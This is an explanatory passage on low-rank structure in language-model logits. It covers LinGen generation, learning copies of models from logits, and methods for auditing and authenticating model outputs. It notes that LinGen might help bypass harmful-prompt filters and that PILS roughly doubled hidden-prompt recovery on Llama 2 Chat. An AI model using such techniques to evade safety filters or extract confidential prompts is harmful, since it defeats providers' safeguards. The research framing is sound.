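The softmax bottleneck applies to each next-token prediction separately. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* describes a related pattern over longer stretches of text. It arranges centred logits in a matrix with one row for each opening and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening followed by the continuation.

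The single-step limit doesn't explain why this matrix should have low rank. The columns for one continuation have rank at most d. With 4,000 continuations, the bound becomes 4,000d, which exceeds the number of openings in the experiments and so doesn't constrain the matrix's rank.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens. For each combination of opening and continuation, one token, chosen at random, has a logit of 1 and the other has a logit of −1. One dimension is enough for any single prediction, but with 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations, the matrix almost certainly has rank 4,000.

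In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i to the power −0.536. When the exponent is below −0.5, the sum of the squared singular values converges, so for any chosen relative error, a fixed number of dimensions is enough to approximate the matrix even as it grows. An untrained 1-billion-parameter model had an exponent of −0.374, so the faster decay emerges during training.

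The fixed number can still be very large. If the trained model's pattern continued indefinitely, capturing half of the matrix's squared size would take about 8,600 dimensions, and capturing 90 per cent would take about 40 trillion.

An experiment with a generation method called LinGen gives more practical evidence. LinGen expresses a target opening's row of logits as a weighted sum of other openings' rows. It then runs the model only on those other openings, combines their logits with the same weights to choose each next token, and appends that token to all of them. Even when the other openings were randomly shuffled tokens, the output reflected the target opening, and LinGen's predictions were closer to the model's normal predictions than an earlier checkpoint's were.

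Weights fitted to the next token alone worked well for the first generated token but much worse for later ones, so LinGen needs more than the single-step structure to work.

LinGen might one day help users get around filters that block harmful prompts, but in the experiments, finding the weights required running the model on the target prompt. The paper suggests using another model to find them, because the relations between openings partly carry over from one model to another. Structure that models share is also less useful for telling them apart.

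Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an algorithm can efficiently learn a close copy of a model from its logits if the error of the low-rank approximation falls fast enough as the rank increases. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires a much faster decline, so it doesn't apply to models like this one. However, a simplified version of the algorithm learned to write short, mostly readable sentences from a small model trained on children's stories.

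### Accountability and confidentiality

The methods require different kinds of access:

| Method | Access needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Output-space test | At least d + 2 log-probabilities from one step | W or d independent full outputs |
| Update detection | Enough outputs to find the output space before and after | None |
| Ellipse test | At least d + 1 log-probabilities from one step | W and the normalisation parameters |
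| Ranking test | The order of up to about d tokens | W |
| PILS | About d log-probabilities from each of many steps | An inverter trained on the model |
| LinGen | Next-token logits for any chosen text | Weights for the target prompt |

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues defended open interfaces as a way for customers to check the models they use. They considered prompt recovery a known threat that their method only made cheaper. PILS weakens this argument, because cheaper outputs allowed it to at least roughly double the best earlier recovery rates on Llama 2 Chat.

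The ellipse could support a more limited form of accountability. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring providers to share their models' ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the output's log-probabilities against the ellipse.

The user would need to have saved thousands of log-probabilities, since the text alone is not enough. A match would authenticate the distributions but would not show which prompt produced them. The third party could also forge outputs, because anyone who knows the ellipse can generate points on it. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output give much stronger guarantees, but they greatly increase the computation needed to run the model.

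Most frontier models no longer return log-probabilities, so customers can't run these tests. Providers could restore access for auditors only, which would protect hidden prompts from the public. But the auditors would also need outputs from the service that customers use, because a separate interface could run a different model.
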